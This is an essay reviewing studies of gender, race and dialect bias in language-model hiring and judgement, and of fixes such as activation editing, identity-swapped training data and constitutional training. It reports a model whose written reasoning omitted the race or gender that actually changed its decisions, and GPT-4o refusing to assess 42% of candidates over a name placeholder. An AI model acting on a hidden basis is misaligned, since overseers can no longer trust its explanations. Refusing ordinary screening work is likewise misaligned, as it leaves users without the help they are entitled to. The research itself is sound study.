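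Telling a model to ignore someone's group seems to work poorly when the group is still visible. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested an instruction in Japanese that told five models to disregard each candidate's name and gender. Overall, the preference for women hardly changed, though it shrank slightly in some models and grew in Llama. Removing the names worked much better, because the name was the main clue to gender. But GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the candidates, apparently because the placeholder for the missing name triggered its safety filter.

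Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions can work in a simple test but fail in more realistic conditions. They gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender, along with one of four warnings against discrimination. In the simple test, the differences in interview rates nearly disappeared. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points.

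Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, as the reasoning explanation would predict. But it came back when the prompt told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (Karvonen and Marks had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. So a school could check a model's explanations for sexist remarks and find none, even if a pupil's gender had determined which explanation she got.

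### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the models' internal states. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and it often encodes a characteristic such as gender along a particular direction in the space those numbers describe. To find the direction, they averaged the model's internal states for texts about men and for texts about women, then took the difference. They did the same for race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its state along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

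*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the model's state, *u* is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint. The product *v* · *u* measures how far along the direction the state lies. If this product averages 3 for texts about men and 1 for texts about women, the midpoint is 2, and the edit sets the product to 2 for every candidate without changing the rest of the state.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would have remained if only names were removed. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and the drop was small for most models.

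This is the strongest evidence so far that a correction can keep working when the prompt changes. But the method requires access to a model's internal states, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it. It also imposes the first target, because it makes the model treat everyone as if they were halfway between the groups. That suits an employer who wants equal treatment. The experiment didn't test whether the method also makes the model less able to recognize why evening classes affect girls more than boys. If it does, it could be the wrong tool for the school.

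### Changing what the model learns

If the bias comes from the training text, developers can add copies with the identities swapped, so that "got lucky" is said of men as often as of women. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a model to choose replacements that sound natural, so "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" and not "oldmen researcher". In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a text classifier trained with simple gender swaps was 96.3% accurate on examples about men and 95.6% on examples about women, a much smaller gap than before the swaps were added.

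However, equal accuracy in sorting texts is an easier goal than equal explanations. Swapping genders can also make true sentences false. If a university didn't admit women, a sentence saying so becomes false when "women" is changed to "men", and a model trained on both versions may not learn which group was excluded.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried matched examples on a harder problem. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. Models rated the tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and generally rated the standard versions more favourably. The researchers then trained a Llama model to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. This reduced the bias for half of the traits when the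 model rated tweets separately, but increased it for eight of the 12 when the model compared the two versions side by side.

*Position* (2026) argues that such surprises are normal, because no theory yet predicts how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour. Developers have to make the change and see what happens.

People can also train a model on written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method Anthropic calls constitutional AI. People write a list of rules, a copy of the model criticises the model's answers by those rules, and the model revises the answers. The model later judges which of two answers follows the rules better, and further training rewards the kind it picks. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar idea without retraining: a model checks its words against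 eight fairness principles as it writes.

Written principles suit a bias that comes from norms about what to say, because they replace those norms with others. They also make the goal of the correction public. A developer could write "mention obstacles the person faced" or "never consider the person's group", and critics could object to either. But a model can learn to follow a rule in the situations its developers thought of and keep its old bias everywhere else.

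### Biases that no longer show

The best-known example is from an earlier generation of models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared what models said about African Americans with how the models judged speakers of African American English. To test the second, the researchers might show a model a sentence beginning "I be so happy" or "I am so happy" and ask what the speaker was like, without ever mentioning race.

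Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the stereotypes the models openly associated with African Americans improved from −0.22 to 1.05, but those they associated with African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models they tested convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard English.

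Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed the racism they knew to look for. Overt racism is easy to recognise in text, but few people notice prejudice about grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes later research suggesting that training can even reinforce this prejudice, because the models that score answers during training often rate standard English higher.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast with a different method. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then adapted a psychological test of association, in which a model writes one of two names or groups next to each word in a list. GPT-4 typically assigned five of seven science subjects to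 "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl". On average, the eight models they tested showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

These tests force a choice, so even a weak association can decide the answer. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 one Black and one white candidate and asked which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary, so it had to choose one of them for the secretary job. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 would have turned down the Black candidate for the executive job if it had judged each candidate separately. But employers often compare candidates, and Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias in side-by-side comparisons.

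Kondapally and colleagues disagree with Hofmann about the effect of naming the dialect in the prompt, which often made the bias worse in their side-by-side comparisons. This is hard to explain if later training had taught models to be careful whenever a group is mentioned. Perhaps it taught them to be careful about race but not about the name of a dialect. The largest gaps were in traits such as articulateness and incoherence, which partly describe the writing itself. The models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, were well behind the best available when the study appeared in 2026.

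A correction can also work for one kind of judgement and not for another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man. A developer who checked only the hiring decisions would have concluded that the models were no longer biased against women. Anyone correcting unequal attribution should therefore test a model's explanations, forecasts and decisions about the same people.

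### When the favoured group changes

Corrections may also have gone too far. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, and many favoured Black applicants. Gao's team compares these gaps with a field experiment in which 108 large American companies contacted white applicants 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black ones. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3 points, a gap nearly twice as large in the opposite direction. Models that favoured Black applicants more also tended to favour women more, which suggests a common cause in how companies train them.

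The Japanese study suggests the same. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so a model that reproduced the country's hierarchy should have favoured men. The study mentions, but does not test, the hypothesis that training on human feedback overcorrects for a preference for men in the original text.

Whether this counts as overcorrection depends on the target. Gao and colleagues think a hiring system should treat equally qualified people equally, so they object to a gap in either direction. Under the third target, a preference for Black applicants might be justified, because the same job history is stronger evidence of ability in someone who had to overcome discrimination.

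The models don't seem to be making this calculation, though. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the preference depended on whether the prompt included a paragraph about Meta's culture, which shouldn't affect an allowance for obstacles. They suspected that the paragraph's praise of diversity was responsible, but when they removed it, the preference stayed about the same size. A preference is hard to defend as a correction for past injustice when nobody chose its size and it varies with details unrelated to the candidate.

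### Is changing the model enough?

If unequal attribution comes from differences in power, someone could conclude that correcting models matters little compared with who sets the standard and how people use the models' answers.

One reason to agree is that a model's answer is often only the first step in a decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for jobs at a company. A biased model selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews, and the managers then hire 40% of the men they meet and 20% of the women, which makes 24 men and 8 women. If developers correct the model so that it selects 50 of each, the managers hire 20 men and 10 women. The correction helps, but the managers still hire twice as many men as women.

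The corrections described above also leave the most important choices to whoever is in charge. An employer decides whether to demand the top 10%, and a developer decides which principles to write. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes the second choice easier to examine by training the same model on two different sets of principles and comparing the results, but such an experiment can't determine whose principles to adopt. A better model also can't change when the school holds its preparation classes. If they stay in the evening, girls will keep passing less often, and a model later trained on those results could acquire the low expectations again.

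Changing the model can still help the applicants it screens, even if it does nothing for applicants elsewhere. At the field experiment's gap of 1.6 points, 160 fewer of every 10,000 Black applicants would hear back. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test, so using it in place of human screeners might get most of those 160 a call. I am cautious about that estimate because Gao and colleagues' prompts left out the kind of detail about a company's culture that brought the bias back in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

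Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one firm, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A biased manager harms the people who apply to one office, whereas a bias in widely used software could harm the same applicant at many companies. Successfully correcting that software would affect applicants just as widely.

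Laws can limit developers' and employers' freedom to choose their own standard. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires continued monitoring. But someone still has to choose what an audit measures. An audit that compared only interview rates would miss the lower pay that models recommended for women, and it would not test how a model explains anyone's success.

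The power view itself gives a reason to care about those explanations. If unequal attributions help a hierarchy look deserved, a model that stopped attributing women's wins to luck would remove a little of that support, even if the bias began elsewhere. A head teacher who reads that girls are failing because they can't get to the preparation classes may be more willing to move the classes than one who reads that girls lack talent. Similarly, external explanations of poverty made people more willing to redistribute wealth.
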